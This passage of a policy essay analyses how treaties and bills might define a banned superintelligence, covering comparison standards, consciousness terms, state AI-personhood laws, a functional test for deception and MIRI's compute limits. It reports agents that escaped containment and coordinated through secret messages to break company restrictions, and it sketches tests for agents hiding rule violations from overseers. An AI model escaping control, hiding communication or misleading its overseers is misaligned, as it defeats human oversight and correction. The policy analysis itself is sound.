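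The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that existing frontier models meet this condition, so removing the word "match" might not exempt them from the ban.

The September summary also covered AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. News reports of the later text give its definition in one sentence and don't mention this clause, though the later text may still include it. The word "easily" could mean an hour's work by the developer's best engineer or a month's work by a customer.

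Modification could also mean several things, such as removing a filter, connecting the model to a laboratory's equipment or training it further. If continuing a training run counts as modification, the clause might cover an unfinished model that is a week away from superintelligence. An inspector could then stop the project before it succeeded, but someone would have to predict what another week of training would do.

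### Which people the AI must beat

Suppose an AI diagnoses rare diseases better than most family doctors, but worse than the leading specialist in each disease or a team of specialists at a good hospital. A definition that refers only to "human performance" doesn't settle which comparison applies.

Axios quoted Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". This seems to set the bar at the best expert, but it could mean comparing the AI with one person across all fields or with the leading specialist in each field. Nobody is excellent at everything, so an AI that came second to the world's leading specialist in every field would be smarter than any human by the first comparison but not the other.

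The phrase "all humans" in the Future of Life Institute's preamble is ambiguous in another way. It could mean each person separately or everyone working together, including in companies, universities and armies. An AI could outperform every individual person and still be worse than a large drug company at developing medicines. The treaty would allow that AI if "all humans" means humanity as a whole.

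Tools make the comparison harder still. An accountant with a spreadsheet outperforms one with a pencil, and many professionals now work with AI. If human performance includes that help, people improve whenever AI does, and AI may never far outperform them. If it excludes that help, examiners would have to test accountants without tools that most of them now use.

The most useful standard for a treaty is probably the best human expert in each field, using ordinary software but no AI. The average adult is too low a standard because software beats most people at many specialized tasks. A standard based on whole organizations would better match what supporters of a ban fear, which is AI that could defeat a government. But ministries and drug companies have no standard score, and inspectors can't test them.

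### How many tasks, and how large a lead

As with AGI, a definition that requires "all cognitive tasks" would exempt an AI with a single odd weakness. "Nearly all" and "virtually all" allow for such weaknesses but don't specify whether ten failures in 200 tasks are too many.

The result also depends on how examiners divide work into tasks. They could count translation as one task or, with 100 languages, as 9,900 tasks, one for each language translated into each other language. Under the second count, a translation program could beat people at "most tasks" on almost any list, even if it could not do arithmetic. The phrase "domains or tasks" in the American bill makes this worse because a prosecutor could count whichever helped the case. An agreed list attached to the treaty would prevent this, but negotiators would argue over what to include.

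Drafters also have to decide how far an AI must surpass humans to count as superintelligent. In chess, they could define "greatly exceeds" as a specific rating gap. A player rated 400 points above an opponent, for example, would be expected to win about 91% of the available points. Most mental work has no such scale. Judges could compare reports by a human and an AI, without knowing which was which, and count how often they preferred the AI's. But if they preferred it 95 times in 100, it might have been only slightly better almost every time.

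In some tasks, a large lead over people is impossible because people can already do them perfectly. A careful child can play noughts and crosses well enough that the best AI can only draw, and people can add up a short bill or proofread a label without error. Taken literally, a requirement to "significantly outperform" people at essentially all tasks might exempt every possible machine if the list included enough tasks like these. Examiners would have to leave them out.

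Small changes in wording can move the hard cases in or out:

| Change | Case affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" becomes "exceed" | An AI exactly as good as professionals at most office work | Moves out, unless speed counts |
| "A broad range" becomes "nearly all" | A frontier agent that beats experts at many tasks but makes mistakes in simple ones | Moves out |
| "Humans" becomes "the best human experts" | An AI slightly better than the typical professional | Moves out |
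| "Exhibits" becomes "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | An unfinished training run | May move in |
| "System" becomes "system or group of systems working together" | A large team of agents | May move in |

### Superhuman at mathematics

AI's results in mathematics show why the range of work matters. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed the next month. This conjecture about prime numbers had gone unproved since 1859.

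According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It made progress on about 9% of them. That is a low success rate, but no mathematician has ever produced results on hundreds of research problems at once, so the model is superhuman at mathematical research by almost any human standard.

A model that could do only mathematics would not be a superintelligence under any of the comparative wordings above, because mathematics is one field. Drafters could cover it by banning AI that exceeds human ability in "any" domain, but that would also ban pocket calculators. A reader of the online magazine Persuasion remarked that computers have been better than humans at math "from day one".

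Requiring breadth therefore protects useful scientific tools, as Casar wants. But the ban on superintelligence, like a ban on AGI, would then miss an AI that is superhuman only at designing better AI, so a treaty would need a separate rule for such systems.

### Teams of agents

The comparative definitions also refer to an intellect, an AI or a system in the singular, which can be awkward to apply to agents that act together. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the OpenAI agents that escaped containment in July 2026 sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective".

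Tests of single agents might reveal little about what they can do together, so a treaty definition that applies to one system at a time could fail to cover a team of agents.

*Article II* deals with a similar problem in hardware. It treats AI chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or are "networked to perform workloads together". Drafters could borrow the last test and treat agents as one system when they work together on a task. Connection speed would be a less useful test, because agents can coordinate through short text messages that need little bandwidth.

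If a team of agents counts as one system, it is again unclear whom to compare it with. A thousand ordinary agents might outperform any individual, as most companies do, without being superintelligent in a sense that worries anyone. Comparing the team with a human organization would be fairer, but the definition would have to specify the organization's size. An organization with as many workers as the team has agents might cost a thousand times as much, while one with the same budget might employ three people.

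Some skeptics argue that superintelligence already exists. A stock market combines the knowledge of millions of people and often sets prices better than any one of them could. The internet and its users can together answer more questions than any scholar. If these count as superintelligence, a ban would either come too late to prevent it or prohibit systems that the modern economy depends on.

Bostrom wrote in his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that companies and the scientific community do not qualify as superintelligence, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A lawyer could also argue that a stock market doesn't qualify because it isn't an AI system.

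Both answers hold for now, but they depend on people doing most of the work. A company staffed almost entirely by AI agents could hold a conversation through any one of those agents, and it would be much harder to deny that the company was an AI system. A definition that excludes "organizations" without qualification would exempt such a company.

### AI that could destroy humanity

MIRI's draft treaty avoids counting tasks because its criterion is whether an AI could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The American bill has a similar clause alongside its comparison with people. This criterion is closer to the reason for the ban. It would cover a dangerous AI with odd weaknesses and permit one that beat every human expert but could not destroy humanity.

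*Article II* also requires that the danger come from "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance". Without those words, the definition might cover a simple program that is dangerous but not intelligent, such as one that launches a nuclear arsenal whenever a sensor fails.

Nobody can test the definition directly, so testers would have to rely on indirect evidence. They could check whether the AI can break into secure computers, design a virus, earn money and persuade people to help it. They would then have to judge whether it could combine these abilities into a plan that worked. If a plan has five independent steps, and testers put the chance of success at each between 50% and 90%, the chance that all five succeed is between 3% and 59%. An AI might also find another plan or try again after a failure, which would raise the odds by an unknown amount.

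The conditions of the test matter too. An AI with no internet connection may be unable to harm anyone, whereas the same AI with money, a laboratory and human accomplices may be very dangerous. The word "could" doesn't specify which conditions the testers should assume. For a superintelligence ban, it would be safer to assume that somebody has removed the safeguards and is helping the AI, but the ban would then cover more systems.

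The answer even depends on the state of the world. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan suggested that AI could develop vaccines rapidly, perhaps even a universal one. If it did, a system that could once have killed everyone with a new virus might no longer be able to. It would then stop being a superintelligence in law, even though its code had not changed. Weaker public health systems could have the opposite effect.

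Deciding who should run the test is as hard as choosing the test. The developer knows the system best but has a strong reason to find it harmless, while a rival government has a reason to find it dangerous. S. 2938 would give the job of assessing superintelligence to the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and can conduct secret tests. China would probably not accept the department's verdict on a Chinese model or hand the model over. An international agency would be more neutral, but it would need the skills to judge plans for biological and cyber attacks, and member states would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors develop those skills.

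A positive test result would come too late, because the AI would already exist by the time testers concluded that it could destroy humanity. This is why Article I of the draft treaty also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

National versions of the outcome test are easier to apply but much broader. Sanders and Casar's summary lists "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way of disempowering humanity. An AI that spread false stories about an election might undermine a government without threatening the human species. ControlAI's draft is easier to apply because officials can run exercises to see whether an AI gets past the police or the army. But an AI could defeat one police force's computers and still be far less capable than a superintelligence, and a hostile government might manage the same thing with existing tools.

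### Banning something that doesn't exist

Kaplan was replying to an article in the same magazine by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, who wanted a treaty to ban superintelligence. Kaplan's reply is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist".

A law can ban something that nobody has yet done. Britain made human reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person, and the Environmental Modification Convention covered artificial earthquakes, although nobody could cause them. But scientists had already cloned a sheep, so the British drafters knew which procedure to forbid. They made it illegal to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilization. A ban on superintelligence is harder to draft because nobody can yet name the step that turns an ordinary AI into a superintelligence.

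Kaplan's more detailed argument is that no clear test separates current AI from superintelligence, or research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced AI research. In his view, an effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and withdraw frontier systems from the market.

Supporters can accept part of this, since MIRI's draft already forbids steps towards superintelligence. They and Kaplan disagree more about whether the danger justifies stopping well short of the line than about whether the line is sharp. Kaplan thinks it doesn't, because he expects AI to save many lives and sees no persuasive evidence that it will form its own goals.

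Kaplan's doubts about AI's goals don't affect the definitions much, because nearly all of the definitions concern what a system can do, regardless of its goals. Kaplan mentions that a malicious person could order an AI to wipe out humanity. *Article II* would cover an AI with that ability even if it had no goals of its own.

He also argues that intelligence can't be measured because it is a subjective judgment, more like "beauty" or "virtue", and notes that a machine may pass the bar exam without being able to practice law. This is a good reason to keep the word "intelligence" out of the legal test and to distrust exam scores. It is a weaker objection to measuring performance, since a court can find that a program beats every grandmaster at chess without a theory of intelligence. One reader asked why the argument mattered when AI was plainly getting better at programming, writing and mathematics.

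Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related objection on X in May 2024. He wrote that worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people was like worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers could not have made such aircraft safe before somebody invented the turbojet. He added that researchers did not yet have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

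LeCun's comparison with cats no longer holds in mathematics, though he was thinking partly of how well a cat understands the physical world. His point about aircraft is stronger, but it concerns safety more than definition. An engineer has to know how a jet engine works to write safety rules for it, but a government in 1925 could have banned fast airliners without that knowledge, by forbidding passenger flights above 800 km/h. The law would have been clear and easy to apply, but it would have been a mistake, because it would have outlawed a technology that turned out to be very useful and quite safe. The aircraft comparison therefore gives governments a reason to doubt that a ban is wise, but not to doubt that they can define one.

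After the First World War, governments defined an aircraft in aviation law as a machine that gets its support in the atmosphere from the reactions of the air. The definition later covered jets without any change, and governments did not amend it until 1967, when they excluded hovercraft. The drafters could write it because they knew what all aircraft had in common, while people who try to define superintelligence have to guess what such systems will have in common.

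Kaplan's alternative to a ban also needs a definition. He wants experts to monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful" of the new AI systems, so somebody must decide which systems those are. Similarly, a Persuasion reader noted that regulating capabilities instead of superintelligence would still require someone to define which capabilities matter. A mistake would do less harm under Kaplan's scheme, however, because a company whose system was wrongly included would have to submit it for testing rather than shut it down.

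## Consciousness and other mental terms in treaty language

The definitions of superintelligence compared so far describe what an AI can do, and none mentions consciousness. In public debate, people often confuse superintelligence with consciousness. A lawmaker who pictures the danger as a machine "waking up" may want the treaty to cover conscious machines, but including that term would make the ban very hard to enforce.

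### Consciousness, sentience and intelligence

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a stubbed toe. Philosophers often say that there is "something it is like" to be that being. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) found the word difficult to define further, so they explained it with examples in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. People experience looking at a screen, but they don't experience their brains regulating hormones or storing old addresses.

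"Sentience" can mean consciousness in general or the ability to feel pleasure or pain, the meaning that matters most in arguments about animal welfare. It can also mean having senses, in which case a doorbell with a camera might count as sentient.

In a ban, "intelligence" would mean the ability to do mental work, which doesn't require feelings, as far as anyone can tell. Hardly anybody thinks a chess program enjoys beating a grandmaster. A mouse can't play chess but almost certainly feels pain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) that a conscious machine with little intelligence might still suffer intensely.

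*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report led from Google DeepMind, agrees that consciousness and intelligence are separate in principle. But it argues that the features theories associate with consciousness closely overlap with those general intelligence needs, so more capable systems may also become stronger candidates for consciousness. It calls this part of the report speculative and highly contested. Even if the argument is right, an inspector could not infer consciousness from intelligence, or intelligence from consciousness.

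Some of the confusion comes from the term "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. He rejected the claim with a thought experiment, summarized in *Consciousness and AI* (Butlin 2026), in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating symbols and produces sensible Chinese replies without understanding them. Other writers later used "strong AI" for a machine as capable as a person, which is roughly AGI. A program that answered every question in perfect Chinese might be strong AI in the later sense but not in Searle's.

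Fiction adds to the confusion. In *Terminator 2*, a military computer becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. A computer with the same abilities and a goal that required it to keep running could do the same without feeling anything, but the audience naturally takes self-awareness to be the cause.

"Human-like" is ambiguous too, because it can mean performing like a person or feeling like one. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as technology that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and declares all such technology nonsentient.

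### A ban on conscious machines

Suppose a treaty banned "conscious AI that far exceeds human ability", and a company built a system that could break into any military network. The company could admit the system's abilities but deny that it was conscious. If the denial was true, the system would be lawful. But the system would be equally dangerous whether or not it was conscious, so requiring consciousness would exempt some of the systems that the ban is meant to stop.

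A court could not settle whether an AI system is conscious by asking experts, because they disagree too widely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, according to *AI and Consciousness*. Two years earlier, the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that the chance of conscious AI within a decade was about 25%. Biological naturalists hold that only living things can be conscious. If a judge accepted their view, the treaty would never apply to an ordinary computer, however powerful.

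An inspector also couldn't rely on the system's statements about itself. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, and they can use post-training to make a model claim or deny having them. Butlin describes this as part of the "gaming problem", in which behavior that is good evidence of consciousness in an animal may have a different cause in a machine. The methods doctors use to examine brain activity in patients who can't speak probably don't work on AI. Some philosophers even think it could be neither true nor false that certain AI systems are conscious.

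Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system is conscious. Treaty drafters would be wise to do the same, even if they need more exact wording elsewhere.

### Why indicators are not a legal test

To make AI consciousness easier to study, Butlin and colleagues used several scientific theories of human consciousness to derive fourteen indicators that researchers can look for in a machine. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that the brain has many specialized processes working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all of them. Four of the indicators correspond to parts of this arrangement, including the limited capacity and the broadcast.

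The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. A system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious, but the method sets no threshold. In 2023 the team found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, and saw no obvious barrier to building one that was.

The estimated chance that an AI is conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is used, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an expert thinks functionalism has a 60% chance of being true, global workspace theory has a 40% chance of being true if functionalism is, and a given AI has a 50% chance of having the right kind of workspace. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that the AI is conscious in the way global workspace theory describes. A biological naturalist could accept every technical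 finding about the same AI and put the chance near zero.

The team revised the approach in 2025. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* examines that revision and questions whether people are in a position to judge that any specific AI is conscious. The latest paper, *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* by Butlin, Bayne and colleagues (2026), addresses the problem of mimicry.

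Other researchers have turned indicators into probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a model with 206 indicators. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each one, and the model averages the results from competing views of consciousness, giving more weight to the more plausible views. Chandaria and colleagues applied their own model to current language models. The resulting probabilities of consciousness ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on which theories they favored and how they read the evidence. They warn that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an established estimate.

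These methods can help a company decide how cautious to be, but they would be of little use to a prosecutor. If governments set the legal limit at 20%, they would still have to agree on how much weight to give each theory. A developer might also be able to redesign a system to remove an indicator, such as the bottleneck, while keeping its dangerous abilities.

### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an "explosion" of suffering, because people could copy a suffering program many times. He argues that nobody can calculate this risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that it is unethical to run incalculable risks on such a scale.

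Metzinger suggests that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It can be in states that it wants to end.
- It can't recognize these states as internal representations, and so can't distance itself from them.

If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four conditions. He thinks people should give moral consideration to any system that meets all four, though he doesn't claim that such a system must suffer.

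Metzinger's ban needs a different definition from a superintelligence ban because it is meant to prevent suffering in machines rather than danger to people. It would cover a simple robot that felt pain but posed no threat to humanity, and would not cover an unconscious system that could defeat every army. The conditions for lifting the two bans would also differ, since proof that a machine was safe for people would not show that it didn't suffer.

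A grant application might prove that a laboratory was aiming at consciousness, but Metzinger's phrase "knowingly risks" is much vaguer. If someone were charged for training a large language model, prosecutors could cite the 80% figure and defense lawyers the 1%. Metzinger also acknowledges that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it, so a strict ban could stop the work governments would need to know when to lift the ban.

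*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's proposed moratorium unsound as formulated and says it rests on a category error. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) is more permissive and sets out principles for conducting such research. Governments that shared Metzinger's concern could negotiate a separate agreement. Combining that aim with the superintelligence ban in one definition would give skeptics about machine consciousness a reason to reject the ban.

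### State laws on AI sentience and personhood

Several American states have tried to settle the legal side of the question through legislation. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted nine states that had passed or considered laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Its June account needs two corrections, because Tennessee's measure had already become law in April, according to FastDemocracy, and Oklahoma's had died in the state senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

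| State | What the measure does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person" | Became law in April |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2, then died in the Senate |
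| Ohio and Missouri | Declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood | Listed as pending in June |
| South Carolina and Washington | Deny personhood to AI and other nonhuman things | Listed as pending in June |

Legal personhood is different from consciousness. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property and be a party to lawsuits, though nobody thinks it feels pain. Legislatures decide what counts as a legal person for reasons that have little to do with science. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states that deny personhood to AI have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. After voters in one city gave rights to a river, a bill in Washington proposed denying legal status to both AI and the weather.

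The Ohio and Missouri bills go further by asserting that AI is not sentient. Missouri's would declare this for all purposes of state law, according to the official summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio bill's sponsor answered that humans bear God's image. None of the nine measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. The Regulatory Review contrasts them with Britain's approach to animals, in which a standing committee advises on sentience as the science develops.

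Sponsors of these measures often have the reasonable aim of stopping companies from blaming accidents on their software. The Ohio bill achieves this in separate clauses that make owners and developers responsible for harm. Those clauses would work just as well without the bill's declaration about sentience, and Tennessee did not use one. Treaty drafters could follow Tennessee's example and state the legal result they want without addressing the nature of the machine's mind.

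A state's declaration could not cancel a national ban, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. But if the ban covered only "conscious" systems, a company would quote the declaration in court.

### Destroying a system that might be conscious

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons, and an AI treaty might similarly require governments to destroy forbidden systems. Unlike destroying a chemical weapon, deleting an AI could seriously wrong the AI itself if it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake.

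*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes rules for acting under this uncertainty. It sorts the evidence about consciousness into five dimensions relevant to welfare and ties them to duties of protection, some of which begin at a threshold while others increase gradually. A country that adopted such rules could be obliged to protect a system that the treaty required it to delete. Chandaria and colleagues also warn that rights for AI that feels nothing could obstruct safety work, for example by forbidding intrusive monitoring.

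It isn't clear which deletion would matter. Chalmers has asked whether the conscious subject, if there is one, would be the model, the hardware running it, a single conversation, or something that continues across conversations. Depending on the answer, a user who closes a chat might be ending a life or doing no harm.

Negotiators could avoid much of the problem by requiring governments to shut a system down at once but leaving the decision to erase it for later. A stored model performs no computation, so under most theories it would not suffer in storage. But someone might steal it. For a system thought capable of destroying humanity, governments could reasonably decide that this risk outweighs the possible wrong of erasing it.

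The treaty could also state that nothing in it implies a view on whether any AI is conscious. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a similar clause on territorial claims, which allowed governments to cooperate without agreeing on who owned the land.

### Rewriting mental words

A treaty that leaves out "conscious" can still contain other mental words. MIRI's draft refers to an AI that could "plan" humanity's destruction, and the American bill lists deceiving humans among its precursor traits. Campaigners also warn of systems that "seek" power. These words cause little trouble when they describe people, whose intentions courts judge every day, but a defense lawyer could argue that a machine can't intend or deceive because it has no mind.

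In response, drafters can define the word by what the system does under stated conditions. New York did something like this in October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's new law lists a dozen features that companion chatbots may not use with children. A judge can compare a chatbot's messages with the list without deciding what, if anything, the chatbot wanted.

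Deception is a harder case. In ordinary speech, people deceive someone when they know the truth and deliberately make that person believe something false. Knowledge, purpose and falsehood all have to go into the functional version:

1. For "knows the truth", testers check that the system had the correct information, for example because it used that information earlier in the same task.
2. For "makes someone believe something false", they check whether its report would mislead a reasonable reader.
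3. For "deliberately", they check whether misleading reports become more common when they help the system complete its task or avoid a restriction.

A treaty clause might then read:

> A system deceives its overseers if it gives them misleading reports about its own actions while it has the correct information, and does so substantially more often when misleading them helps it complete a task or avoid a restriction.

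Suppose testers run 1,000 trials in which an agent breaks a rule and then has to report what it did. In 500 of them, an honest report would make the agent fail the task, and in the other 500 it would not affect the result. If the agent hides the violation 120 times in the first group (24%) and 10 times in the second (2%), the clause would probably apply. If the counts are 60 and 58, the agent is unreliable, but the results show little sign that the incentive affects its reports. Negotiators would still have to decide how big a gap is "substantial".

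The rewritten clause covers only reports to overseers, so it would not apply to a system that fooled voters or bank staff. Widening it to cover everyone would catch a poker program, which bluffs more when bluffing helps it win. More seriously, the clause describes only how a system behaved in certain tests, whereas people who call a colleague deceitful expect trouble in situations they haven't seen yet. A system might pass every test and still mislead its overseers in a way nobody had thought to test. The clause also drops the moral blame that "deceive" carries, but this matters little because the treaty would punish people, not software.

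The other mental words involve similar compromises:

| Word | A functional version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chooses a series of steps towards a result and changes them when one fails | Covers a satnav that finds a new route |
| Seek power | Repeatedly obtains money, accounts or computing power that its task doesn't require | Misses a task that requires a dangerous amount of power |
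| Intend | Keeps producing the same result by other means when testers block the first | Can't always separate an aim from a side effect |

Some mental terms may remain even after careful rewriting. Butlin and colleagues describe agency functionally, as learning from feedback and choosing outputs "so as to pursue goals", but "pursue" and "goals" could also need defining. Drafters can stop defining terms once testers from rival countries would reach the same result for the same system.

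### One treaty in several languages

Those testers may be working from texts in different languages. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, governments must interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A word has a special meaning if the parties intended one. China has joined the convention, and the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law without having joined.

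"Ordinary meaning" does little to settle the meaning of "consciousness", because the word has several ordinary meanings. It could also cause problems for "superintelligence", now that the White House uses the term for AI in general. A definition in the treaty would override everyday usage.

Under Article 33, when a treaty is authentic in two languages, both texts have equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in each. If the meanings differ and the usual methods don't resolve the difference, interpreters must choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that these presumptions provide "a mere veneer of certainty".

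The Cambridge International Law Journal published a piece on whether arbitrators who can't read a treaty's authentic texts can apply them uniformly. It cites three cases against Turkmenistan under its investment treaty with Turkey. The tribunals interpreted the same clause, on the use of local courts before arbitration, but disagreed about its effect.

Translation into Chinese could change what an AI ban appears to cover. The usual term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", and Chinese writers use the same phrase for the general-purpose AI that the European Union regulates. An English text could therefore ban a machine that matches people at nearly all mental work, while the Chinese text appeared to ban ordinary chatbots. One common translation of "sentience", *ganzhi nengli*, also means the ability to perceive, which a robot with a camera has.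 *Yishi*, the usual word for consciousness, can also mean awareness, as in "safety awareness".

Negotiators could attach a glossary that pairs each English term with a Chinese one and gives both the same functional definition. Test conditions and error rates are easier to translate than words for states of mind, so a clause about misleading reports in 500 trials should keep its meaning in translation better than one about a "deceitful" machine. The text would still contain some ordinary words, such as "misleading" and "substantially", so the two governments would need to work through examples together before signing.

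## Defining the ban by computing power

American and Chinese testers would have fewer words to argue over if the treaty limited the number of computing operations used to build a system. "No more than 10^24 operations" means the same in English and Chinese, and it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Negotiators would limit something developers need to build the system they fear, rather than trying to describe that system. Fisheries regulators similarly cap a boat's engine power and its days at sea, because they can check both before anyone lands a fish.

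Computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, which are data and good ideas. People can count it, detect large concentrations of it and deny it to others, and only a few companies make the chips, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. But it is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a rule is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, would have preferred to limit systems by their abilities. They chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developers train it.

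### The limits in MIRI's draft

The numbers are in Article II, which contains the definitions, Article IV on training and Article V on chips.

| Limit | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including any new training of a model older than the treaty | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban |
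| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place, or linked to work together | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all the code and data, along with an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

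The limit on post-training is lower because the most capable models already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the copies they already have, but substantially modifying a model takes a lot of chips, which inspectors can look for.

"Training run" covers any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, including large trial runs. Developers must count the actual operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so they can't reduce the total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

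But Articles II and IV apply the limits to each run and don't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. A company could propose ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every round would be legal, though together they would use nine times the limit. Inspectors could refuse, since each round would need their approval, but neither article requires them to. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models avoid this problem by counting a model's training compute cumulatively.

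Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. The drafters expect this to be easy for data centers with 100,000 chips and quite difficult for those with fewer than 100, so a stricter limit would be harder to enforce. The limit of 16 is twice the number described as clearly safe in the accompanying book, according to a footnote in the web version on the If Anyone Builds It site.

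### Presuming an intention from a number

No inspector can measure whether an AI could destroy humanity, so a clause in Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is aiming at superintelligence. An inspector can establish the breach and the lack of authorization from chip records and a list of approved runs, without proving what the engineers wanted or what the finished system could do. Article IV forbids the run in any case, so the clause matters mainly because it makes breaching a numerical limit count as an attempt at superintelligence, for which Article XII permits sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

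Domestic law has similar presumptions but usually allows a defense. Courts in Singapore presume that anyone caught with more than two grams of pure heroin meant to sell it, but the accused can try to prove otherwise. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its most powerful class, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. MIRI's clause allows no such defense. A laboratory whose approved run exceeded 10^24 FLOP because of a scheduling error could face the same presumption as one that had hidden a data center. Negotiators could soften the clause by borrowing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's understanding about slight, unintended breaches.

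The presumption would have been wrong about all of the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 so far, since none of them was a superintelligence. The clause still has a use, which is to spare the parties an argument they couldn't settle. But a government that relied on it to justify an airstrike would probably be attacking a system that wasn't a superintelligence.

In addition, the clause replaces the definition only for training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. A superintelligence trained with less would still violate Article I, but to show this the parties would have to go back to asking whether it could destroy humanity.

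### Checking a plan against the limits

A company can estimate the size of a training run before it starts:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

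Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta released two models of about these sizes in 2024. The other figures below come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates.

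| Model | Training FLOP | A new run of this size under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Banned |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Banned |

The company could make the 70-billion-parameter model legal by cutting its training text to 2.3 trillion tokens. The model would be weaker but the same size.

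To apply the formula, inspectors would need to know how a model works. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate the training run's computation about eighteenfold.

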